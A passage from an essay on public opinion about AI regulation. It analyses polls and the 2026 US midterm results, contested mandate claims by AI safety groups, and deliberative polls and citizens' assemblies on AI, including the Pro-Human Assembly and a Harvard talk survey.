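| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | Counted a listed issue among the most important for their vote | 35% (AI) | 64% |
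| NBC exit poll, November | People who had voted | Called an issue a crucial or major factor | 56% (AI and data centers) | 74% |

Most of the rise in both columns must come from the format of the questions, because the war did not become ten times as important to Americans in two months. AI ranked below the war in every poll, and the war ranked below the economy or the cost of living. AI's position relative to other issues was fairly consistent across the polls, but the number of people who cared varied with the poll, so campaigners on each side can pick the number they like.

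People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. Computers and technology got 1%, compared with 30% for poor government leadership, 13% for inflation and 10% for immigration, though some people gave more than one answer. A low share doesn't mean indifference, since crime also got 1% and voters do care about crime. But it is hard to describe the public as alarmed about something that so few people mention unprompted.

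Few respondents chose AI when polls asked them to pick a single issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. It also cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which under 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the issue that would decide their vote, which tied for 19th place. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear in the published chart.

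AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, mentioned AI by name and let respondents choose several issues. The five shares that EconoTimes reports add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three issues. Someone mainly concerned about rent, medical bills and the war could also choose AI without dropping any of them. The 35% is also a share of all adults, including those who never vote, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points.

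Gallup's rating question differs again because people judge each issue separately. In the 2018 midterms, Gallup offered four answers, from "extremely important" to "not that important". If it used the same scale in 2026, the 30% leaves out everyone who chose "very important". The question was about data center construction, so the figure may also leave out people who worry about chatbots or jobs but have no view on construction. Some people also rate nearly every issue highly. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that Democrats gave most issues more importance than Republicans did, which probably reflects how eager they were to vote against the party in power.

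The NBC figure is the highest partly because it combines AI with data centers and adds the 23% of voters who called them a crucial factor to the 33% who called them a major one. In the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of the electorate, about a quarter called AI data centers crucial. If one counts only the top answer on each scale, the prompted polls are much closer together, at between 23% and 35%. The polls suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of Americans treated AI or data centers as a serious voting issue when a pollster brought it up, and that no more than about 3% put it first.

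### An experiment on the wording

Even the prompted figures may be too high. Lundry describes an experiment by the polling firm TrueDot, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters just before the election and randomly split them into two groups. One group rated how much the candidates' positions on data centers affected their vote, and 57% chose "a lot" or "some". The other group first said whether those positions had any effect, and only people who said yes rated its size. Of the second group, 33% chose "a lot" or "some".

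Because respondents were split at random, the 24-point gap almost certainly comes from the wording. People asked to rate an influence tend to say it had some effect, but many will say it made no difference when that answer is easy to give. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer the lower number, but that doesn't explain why two random groups answered so differently. NBC's 56% is close to TrueDot's 57%. NBC used its own wording, so its figure would not necessarily fall as far, but campaigners who quote it should know that an easier way to say "no" might have reduced it to about a third of respondents.

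Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, said that AI came last among the things that drove their vote, at 1%. That figure does not fully capture their views on AI. Mills reports that when the same respondents considered which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This is what one would expect of the inattentive publics that Arnold described, whom a legislator would be unwise to provoke.

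### The case for a few intense voters

Before the election, AI safety groups insisted that AI would move votes, and groups with industry backing replied that people didn't hate it enough to change their votes. Brad Carson, who leads Public First's network of political committees, argued instead that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small part of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues make the same point about gun safety and abortion, which were never among most voters' top five issues but have bases large enough to swing elections.

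A small share of voters could decide a close race over AI. If 3% of voters decided on AI alone, and five in six of them chose the candidate who would regulate it more strictly, that candidate would gain 2.5% of the vote and the opponent 0.5%, a difference of two points. The real effect would be smaller, since many of these people would have voted for that candidate anyway.

This is a good argument for taking AI voters seriously, but it doesn't support the claim to speak for a silent majority. Carson was describing an intense minority, and a minority can bargain with its votes without pretending that everyone agrees with it, as gun owners have done for decades. Activists who tell a senator that 3% of her voters will punish her over AI need evidence about that 3%, but the same evidence wouldn't support a claim that the majority will.

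### Worried, but how engaged?

The best independent survey of worry about AI before the election was an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points. AP-NORC drew its respondents from a randomly recruited panel, while many of the activists' polls used opt-in panels.

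About eight in ten respondents said the government should put a high priority on keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The result comes close to the activists' central concern, and they can cite it without relying on a campaign poll. But hardly anyone would reject that goal, and respondents may have pictured a superintelligence that escapes its makers or an insurance company that lets software deny claims. Protecting American workers was about as popular a priority.

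In the same AP-NORC poll, only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. On that issue, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more and 21% the Republican Party, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. The question was about parties, so it doesn't show whether people who trust neither would trust an advocacy group or think tank, though they might welcome an alternative.

Activists need people who are worried about AI and care enough to act. In the two AP-NORC polls, 64% think AI is moving too fast and 35% count it among their most important issues, but these totals don't show how many people are in both groups. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 35% of the public. It would be zero if everyone who called AI important were among the 36% who don't think it is moving too fast. Those people might be engineers, investors or people who think America is falling behind China. The overlap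 would be 35% if everyone who called AI important also thought it was moving too fast.

So the share who hold both views is between 0% and 35%. The overlap between two groups is at least the sum of their shares minus 100%, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of the two shares. The next table shows these limits for the 64%.

| Measure of engagement | Share | Smallest overlap with the 64% | Largest overlap |
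|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial factor (NBC) | 23% | 0% | 23% |
| Extremely important (Gallup) | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Among the most important issues (AP-NORC) | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| Crucial or major factor (NBC) | 56% | 20% | 56% |

Some people very likely hold both views, because worry is one of the main reasons to care about an issue. If the two views were unrelated, 22% would hold both (64% of 35%), and the real figure is probably higher. But the share holding both can't be a majority on any of the first three measures. On the loosest measure, a majority would require about nine in ten of the people who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor to think that AI is moving too fast. That is possible, though TrueDot's experiment suggests that many of them weren't very engaged.

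These calculations are rough because the polls differ in date and sample. AP-NORC's two surveys were two weeks apart and covered adults, Gallup's rating covered registered voters, and NBC's covered people who had voted. If both AP-NORC shares were too low by their full margins of error, the overlap would lie between about 6% and 39%. A pollster could measure the overlap directly by asking the same people both questions and publishing how many gave both answers.

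If about 80% want the government to prioritize human control and 35% count AI among their most important issues, at least 15% must hold both views. That would be nearly 40 million adults, which isn't a majority but is a large constituency for a movement whose biggest protest drew 300 people.

### Who claimed the result

In FLI's *Statement*, its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman (2026), announced that "the pro-human movement is winning". Kleinman said that Americans in both Republican and Democratic states had "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI" and rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley. According to Kleinman, voters had had enough, and "they want strong and effective guardrails now".

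In some ways this is more careful than what FLI said in 2025. Kleinman did not mention superintelligence or extinction, or claim that anyone had voted for a ban. The grievances in the statement were about companion chatbots for children, lost jobs and unwanted data centers, which are much closer to the concerns people report to pollsters. Most voters probably do want guardrails. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

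Voters in the NBC exit poll ranked corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war and immigration enforcement (73%) well above AI, yet Kleinman presented the election as a judgment on AI. By the tests used for the earlier cases, this is substitution. It places people who voted for a Democrat because of grocery prices in a "pro-human movement" that they may never have heard of.

The remark about Silicon Valley money is also awkward because political committees on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the committees that favor safety rules as a major funding force by October. Anthropic, which backs Public First's network, is as much a Silicon Valley company as its rivals. Voters who wanted to reject candidates backed by AI money would have had to reject some of those Kleinman was celebrating.

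A weaker claim would have served FLI almost as well. Kleinman could have said that many winning candidates had promised to rein in AI, and that polls show most Americans want them to keep that promise. Both statements are easy to defend without knowing why people voted as they did.

The Center for AI Safety was more careful. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, called the results a success for supporters of regulation but said it was "unclear how strongly AI impacted" the races for Congress. They quoted the 56% and added that more voters had cited other factors. The Center had good reason to claim a mandate, so its reporting of evidence against one makes its other claims easier to trust.

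Their newsletter does include one weaker piece of evidence. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who favor regulating AI and data centers, won all six races in which it spent money. But if each of those candidates already had a 90% chance of winning, all six would win slightly more than half the time. The record would be stronger evidence if the committee had mostly backed underdogs.

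*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, which Gardner (2026) wrote with Jennifer Huddleston for the libertarian Cato Institute, separates AI's role in the campaign, its part in ballot questions and voters' decisions, and the effect of the results on policy debates. The separation is useful because one can occur without the others. A candidate can talk about AI constantly without changing anyone's vote, and an election decided by inflation can still change AI policy by changing who writes the laws.

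In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) similarly judged that AI had not decided most people's votes, though those votes would determine what happened to AI. Hashim now expected Congress to pass a stronger safety law, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Transformer's publisher receives money from FLI, so Hashim is another writer on the activists' side of the argument who declined to claim the election as a win for them.

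*The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) made a bolder claim in its subtitle, that Democrats "have a mandate to rein in frontier labs, data centers, and more". Newton, a technology journalist, acknowledged that voters were fed up with prices, the war and corruption, but saw anger at the technology industry as another powerful influence.

Climate campaigners could claim the same voters as AI safety activists. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Climate Power cited a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Climate and AI groups can both cite the vote of someone who may have been worried about her utility bill, so the vote alone doesn't show that she shares either group's concerns.

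The evidence suggests that electricity prices drove opposition to data centers more than concern about AI did. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity prices as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15% who named harms from AI. Lundry concludes that data centers were the visible part of an election about affordability. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters also suggests that much of the opposition was local. It found that 65% opposed data centers in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state, but the same voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally.

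Although the libertarian magazine *Reason* supports data centers, its article *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that they mattered a great deal. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters called data centers the top issue, which the article treats as a sign of strength because nobody would have said so in 2024. It also argues that anger about data centers fed a wider anger about prices. This is a reasonable objection to treating the two as rival issues, since a voter who blames a data center for her electricity bill is voting about both. But she still hasn't expressed a view on how AI companies should test their models, which Newton's mandate to rein in "frontier labs" would require.

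### What a vote for a candidate can show

A voter who wanted stricter AI rules, lower taxes and an end to the Iran war had to choose the candidate who offered the best combination, and her ballot doesn't show which of those positions persuaded her.

An election result can even go against the majority on every issue. Suppose there are five voters and three issues (prices, corruption and AI). Three voters each prefer the Democrats on a different two of the issues, so they vote Democratic. The other two prefer the Republicans on everything, so the Democrats win by three votes to two. Yet on each issue, three of the five voters prefer the Republicans. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Nothing suggests that it happened in 2026, when most people wanted AI regulated. But a party can win whether or not a majority agrees with it about AI, so the result alone can't show whether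 a majority does.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but predominantly voted for Republican candidates. According to Lundry, 62% of Republicans opposed one, compared with 87% of Democrats. Anybody who inferred these Republicans' views on data centers from their votes would have been wrong about most of them. Some Democratic voters must likewise have liked data centers or not cared.

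The national swing to the Democrats is the obvious rival explanation for the success of candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Hashim calls the election, by some measures, the party's best result since Watergate, and Franzen notes that Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The president was unpopular, with approval ratings of 32% and 36% in two fall polls. If his unpopularity alone gave every Democrat an extra eight points, ten Democrats who needed five points and campaigned on AI would all win, and so would ten who needed five points and never mentioned it. Someone who looked only at the first ten might credit their wins to AI regulation, even though they would have won without it.

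Stan reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money, lost their races. This is weak evidence that voters were punishing them for that backing, because so many Republicans lost that year.

Other figures also suggest that AI was not a main cause of the landslide. In AP-NORC's September poll, the parties were practically level on who would handle AI better, so the issue can't easily have given one of them a historic victory. Trump's 31% approval on AI was only slightly below his overall approval, so many people may simply have been giving their opinion of Trump. Climate Power did find a 21-point Democratic advantage, but this was among battleground voters after months of advertising and concerned data centers in particular, so the Democrats may have been ahead on data centers without being ahead on AI.

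There is some evidence on the other side. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". According to Lundry, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee, which had no reason to flatter AI activists, had reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck in a memo. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee had mentioned AI or data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. One campaign's advertisement in Montana featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Professional campaigners evidently thought that AI and data centers could move some votes.

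A better test would compare candidates of the same party. If AI influenced votes, Democrats who campaigned on it should have done better than similar Democrats who didn't. *Reason* cites an analysis finding that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse. This may not mean the message failed, because campaigns in difficult districts may have been more willing to try it. Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the message no longer set the candidates apart. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to account for how competitive each district was, or show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters and compare them with voters who hadn't seen them.

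### What the winners may do

Election winners have authority even when the evidence about voters' reasons is weak. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centers and beat the sitting governor, Greg Abbott. Voters could read that promise before choosing her. She passes the formal test of authorization, and representative government normally entitles her to keep the promise even if most of her supporters chose her for other reasons. Activists can press her to keep it, as Rubenstein thought Oxfam could press Ghana's government to keep its promises.

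This authority covers what candidates promised, and the best-known promises were about data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. Those positions don't commit them to mandatory tests for advanced models, let alone a prohibition on superintelligence. The September CBS poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

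Members of Congress are also unlikely to agree on what they have a mandate to do. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that Democrats won "in huge numbers, but with little consensus", because very different kinds of Democrats won in different places. A moderate from Kansas and a socialist from New York could both say that voters sent them to Washington to deal with AI, but vote against each other's bills.

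A claimed mandate can still influence legislation even if nobody can prove it. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's political committees after watching the largest of them lose its most important race. Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches. If enough legislators believe that voters demanded AI regulation, they will probably pass some, whether or not the activists were right about what voters wanted. This time the voters can respond, and Irwin and colleagues expect them to judge in 2028 what the politicians did about AI.

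### The nuclear freeze referendums

The American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s had much better evidence of public support than AI safety activists have. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In the fall of 1982, ten states put the question on the ballot, and voters approved it in all of them except Arizona. About 60% of the voters across these states were in favor.

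These referendums were advisory, but voters were answering the campaigners' own question, so nobody had to infer their view of the arms race from their view of a nearby missile base. The campaign also had a mass movement behind it, and a rally in New York that June drew up to a million people. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favor of a freeze.

In 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the nuclear freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against the Democratic nominee, Walter Mondale, who supported it. Polls that year still found large majorities in favor of a freeze, so millions of people must have supported one and voted for Reagan anyway. The economy was growing strongly, many voters liked Reagan, and some who supported a freeze may have trusted him more than Mondale to negotiate one.

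The Democrats' landslide in 2026 doesn't show that Americans voted for AI regulation, because most voters were thinking mainly about other issues. For the same reason, Reagan's 1984 landslide didn't show that Americans had rejected the nuclear freeze.

The comparison is inexact because a freeze needed Soviet agreement, which gave supporters a reason to want a tough negotiator, whereas Congress can require American companies to test their models without foreign agreement. A global ban on superintelligence would be more like the freeze. Reagan's victory also didn't end the movement's influence. He had softened his language about nuclear weapons by early 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much of this was due to the freeze campaign.

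## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

The nuclear freeze campaigners could put their own question to voters, who already knew what nuclear weapons were. Most voters know much less about superintelligence, as AI safety activists admit in their own strategy papers. An activist could therefore claim instead to speak for what political scientists call considered opinion, which is what people would think if they learned more about AI and talked it over.

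This claim has some appeal. A patient who asks for antibiotics for a cold would usually prefer her doctor to act on what she would want if she knew antibiotics don't work on viruses. Similarly, a voter who has never heard of an AI treaty might want her senator to support whatever she would favor after a weekend of study.

Nearly everyone believes informed people would agree with them. An AI executive can say that the public would stop worrying if it understood the technology, and an activist can say that it would then demand a ban. Neither claim deserves to be believed until somebody has informed a fair sample of people and recorded what they think. Even then, if Disch is right that representation helps to form people's preferences, whoever informs the sample may create part of the opinion that is recorded.

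### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. In such a poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend or so discussing an issue. At the first one, in Manchester, England, in 1994, about 300 people discussed crime.

Organizers usually pay participants so that people who can't afford to give up a weekend can come. Some people still decline, so researchers compare the first-survey answers of those who came with those of people who didn't. This should show whether the people who came were already more worried about AI.

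Before the event, participants receive a briefing that sets out the main options with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee that includes people from opposing sides checks the briefing. Participants then discuss the issue in randomly assigned small groups, each with a moderator who keeps talkative participants from dominating and offers no opinions. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

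At the end of a deliberative poll, participants answer the original questions again in private, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. They don't have to reach a consensus. Citizens' assemblies also choose members by lot and give them time to study an issue, but they usually last longer and end with recommendations that the members write and vote on together.

Researchers also survey a control group, a similar sample that doesn't deliberate, before and after the deliberation. This matters for AI because the news changes so fast. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, and President Trump replied that the warnings were exaggerated, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Suppose a deliberative poll at the time had found support for a pause rising from 50% to 62%. If support in the control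 group had also risen, from 50% to 57%, the news would probably explain seven of the twelve points and deliberation the other five.

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities in Texas held deliberative polls of their customers. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and Texas went on to build more wind power than any other state. An environmental group that had claimed to speak for what Texans would think after deliberating would have been right about their willingness to pay. But in one of the polls, the share who made renewables their first choice fell from 67% to 16%, while the share who put energy efficiency first rose from 11% to 46%. AI activists who guess at what the public would think after deliberating could likewise be right that support for caution would grow, but miss that people would come to prefer a different kind of caution.

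### What people decided about AI

Fishkin's group, the Deliberative Democracy Lab, has held several such forums on AI. In October 2023 it worked with Meta to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who met online in small groups to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. By the end, most participants in each country thought that AI had a positive impact. Most also thought it was acceptable for chatbots to act like humans and to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as companies told people about it.

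Participants generally became more favorable to AI as they deliberated, which is evidence against the assumption that learning about AI makes people more afraid of it. But Meta has a commercial interest in AI, and the forum covered questions such as what chatbots should remember about their users, not extinction or whether companies should build superintelligence. What participants learned may still have made AI seem more ordinary.

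In late 2025 the lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking travel. Several technology companies helped organize it, and about 500 people in India and the United States deliberated. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial matters. They were more willing to accept these riskier uses with safeguards such as protection for private data and control by the user.

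This is closer to what activists want, since participants made their acceptance depend on safeguards. Ordinary polls that separate regulating AI from stopping it have similar results. Neither forum tested a pause or a prohibition, so neither shows whether people would move towards one. An activist could fairly cite the second forum as evidence that informed people want conditions on risky AI, but a company could cite it to show that they will accept risky AI under the right conditions.

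A British exercise gave its members more freedom. In November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety, the campaign group Connected by Data organized a People's Panel on AI. It selected 11 people to reflect the diversity of England's population. They followed a week of public events about AI and wrote their own recommendations. They asked for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members, and a British system of AI governance centered on citizens. They also wanted support for workers during the transition to AI and a campaign to raise public awareness of it.

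The global body resembles the international oversight that PauseAI and ControlAI want, and nobody had asked the panel a yes-or-no question about it. But the members did not ask for a pause, and much of what they wanted was a say for citizens, which a treaty negotiated by governments wouldn't give them. With only 11 members, the panel's votes would be a poor estimate of national ones. Its recommendations are more useful as a sign of what people bring up when they can set their own agenda.

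The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, covers many more countries. Each round of its Global Dialogues involves about 1,000 people from dozens of countries, who answer questions online in their own words and vote on one another's answers. This reduces the pollster's control over what people can say, which would help reveal the majority's reasons. But members of an online panel are not a random sample of the world, and they don't spend days studying the issue with opposing experts. The dialogues are therefore better evidence of what people think now than of what they would think after studying the issue.

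### An evening at Harvard

The activists have some evidence of their own that learning about the risk changes minds. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys with responses that could be matched.

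For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The people who knew the least beforehand changed their estimates the most.

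| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 15 newcomers in the top row give activists only weak evidence that the public would move at least as much, even if most of the public are newcomers too. Those 15 people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they may have been unusually open to its argument, and people who thought it ridiculous had little reason to come. Only nine of them raised their estimates, which is a small basis for a forecast about a country.

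The first survey shows how unusual the audience was. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, far more than in any national poll. Afterwards, 96% agreed, a gain of about three people, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The median answer at Harvard was already between 40% and 60% before the talk, compared with a median estimate of 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

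The study had no control group, though this matters less over an hour than over a weekend. A bigger worry is that people who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt some pressure to report more alarm, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the shift looks larger than it was. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the self-selected audience.

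Kestin's questions made the event more balanced than an ordinary book talk, but the audience heard one guest make his case, and nobody on stage had come to argue against him. The small drop among self-described experts may mean that Kestin's counterarguments influenced them more, but only two people changed their answers. The audience also gave no opinion on any policy. Someone who left believing AI had a 70% chance of ending humanity might want a treaty, or might think a treaty hopeless and prefer to fund safety research. The study is therefore fair evidence that a good speaker can raise concern among interested people, but very weak evidence of what the public would want its government to do.

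### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held an all-day event in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). FLI's website accurately describes the event as a "convening of leaders & advocates". It was not a citizens' assembly, since the people there largely agreed with the organizers and the speakers were not chosen by lot.

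The speakers were varied. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, a Catholic archbishop, the head of a teachers' union, two Hollywood actors, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, also spoke. A random sample of several hundred Americans would probably not include a senator, and it would include many people who rarely think about AI.

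A deliberative poll would also include people who disagree with FLI. NPR reports that the aim was to convince Congress to act faster. That same week, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. The organizers of a deliberative poll would have had to find someone to make Johnson's case and answer participants' questions. None of the speakers whom Curi and NPR name was known for opposing stronger safeguards.

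FLI also did much to set the agenda well before the event. In January it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a New Orleans hotel for a meeting so secret that guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Aguirre opened the meeting by saying he was excited about a "pro-human future" and telling guests that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated, as G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* recounts. Announcing the organizers' hopes and the majority's opinion at the start would have spoiled a deliberative poll.

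The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in March. The preamble to one version, *Keep The Future Human*, contrasts a "race to replace" people with the path that a "remarkably broad coalition" prefers. The guests may well have influenced the principles that followed, but FLI chose the guests and wrote the preamble.

Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026) calls the principles "extremely popular", citing a poll in which 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Leaders wrote the principles, and the public was involved only afterwards, when respondents approved sentences that few people would reject. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people would have argued about what staying in control requires and what they would give up for it, and then written the principles themselves.

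None of this makes the event improper, since people who agree about something may meet, invite whom they like and lobby Congress. Some speakers also had a constituency of their own. Randi Weingarten, for example, is the elected leader of a teachers' union and can speak for its members on AI in schools. Garcia spoke about what had happened to her son, and she didn't need a mandate to do that.

However, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that the speakers mostly agreed on stronger safeguards but not on which ones. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, and thought the president should act because Congress would be too slow. Weingarten had told Axios beforehand that she wanted politicians to make safety "as important as innovation", which is much milder than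 a ban. FLI therefore couldn't fairly tell a senator that the Assembly had endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

### Who picks the experts

A real deliberative poll on superintelligence would avoid most of these problems, but its organizers would still choose the experts and approve the briefing. This gives them unusual power on AI, because the experts disagree about whether the main danger exists. A panel with one scientist who thinks extinction nearly certain and one who thinks it impossible would look balanced, but participants might never hear from anyone with the typical view among AI researchers, who mostly gave low but nonzero probabilities in the 2023 survey. If the panel instead matched the researchers' views, activists who think that most researchers are wrong or have careers to protect could object.

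Fishkin has opponents share control by putting both sides on the advisory committee, and participants rate the balance of the event afterwards. The AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball similarly agreed on the wording of a poll about SB 1047, which made it more believable. FLI and an industry group could each name half the experts and publish the briefing before anyone knew the results. Organizers could also assign participants at random to two different panels. If support for a prohibition rose by 15 points after one panel and fell by 5 after the other, the choice of experts would be largely determining the results, and nobody should cite either one as the public's considered opinion.

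### When the sample stops resembling the public

Fishkin wants a deliberative poll to be both a mirror, which reflects the whole population, and a filter, which removes hasty or ill-informed opinions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that these aims conflict. The better the filter works, the less the participants' final opinions resemble those of the public, who haven't studied the issue. If a government then follows the participants, it asks everyone else to defer to people they may disagree with.

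In Ontario, 103 randomly chosen citizens spent months studying voting systems and voted 94 to 8 in favor of a new one, but 63% of voters rejected it in a 2007 referendum. In Ireland, by contrast, 64% of the Citizens' Assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban the next year. Irish people had been arguing about abortion for decades, whereas many Ontarians knew little about the proposed system. Superintelligence is probably more like voting systems than abortion in this respect.

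One reply is that the exercise is meant to reveal gaps between the participants and the public. The Ontario assembly may have shown what voters would choose after months of study, even though it poorly predicted what they would choose that October. This is a good reply for a legislator who wants to know whether a policy can survive scrutiny, but it is less reassuring to one who faces an election next year, because she will answer to people who didn't attend. An activist with a favorable deliberative poll should therefore tell her that informed people supported a pause, not that her voters do.

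Lafont thinks such exercises are valuable if campaigners use them to start a public argument. If informed participants want something that the wider public doesn't, the public has a reason to find out why, and can still decide that the participants were wrong. For AI activists, this would mean sending the results to voters as well as lawmakers, along with the arguments that participants found least convincing.

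### Nobody elected the participants either

People chosen by lot have no more authorization from the public than FLI has. Nobody voted for them, and nobody can remove them. They also lack the legal authority of jurors, to whom defenders often compare them, because a university or technology company can't give that authority to the people it invites.

A legislature can give a citizens' assembly some authority. Ireland's parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly and agreed to consider its recommendations, and voters made the final decision in a referendum. Randomly selected participants also have an advantage over activists, because they did not seek the role and mostly have no cause to promote. If they don't make decisions, it matters less that nobody elected them, because they are only providing evidence about the public's views.

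Activists who cite a deliberative poll are a step further removed from the public than its participants are. Suppose 500 randomly chosen Americans deliberated and 60% came to favor a pause. PauseAI would have no authorization from the participants, who themselves had none from the public. The survey after deliberation would show whom participants want to speak for them only if organizers added that question and named several groups, including some from the industry. A legislator could also invite a few participants to testify instead of the activists, including some who had changed their minds and some from the 40% who hadn't been persuaded.
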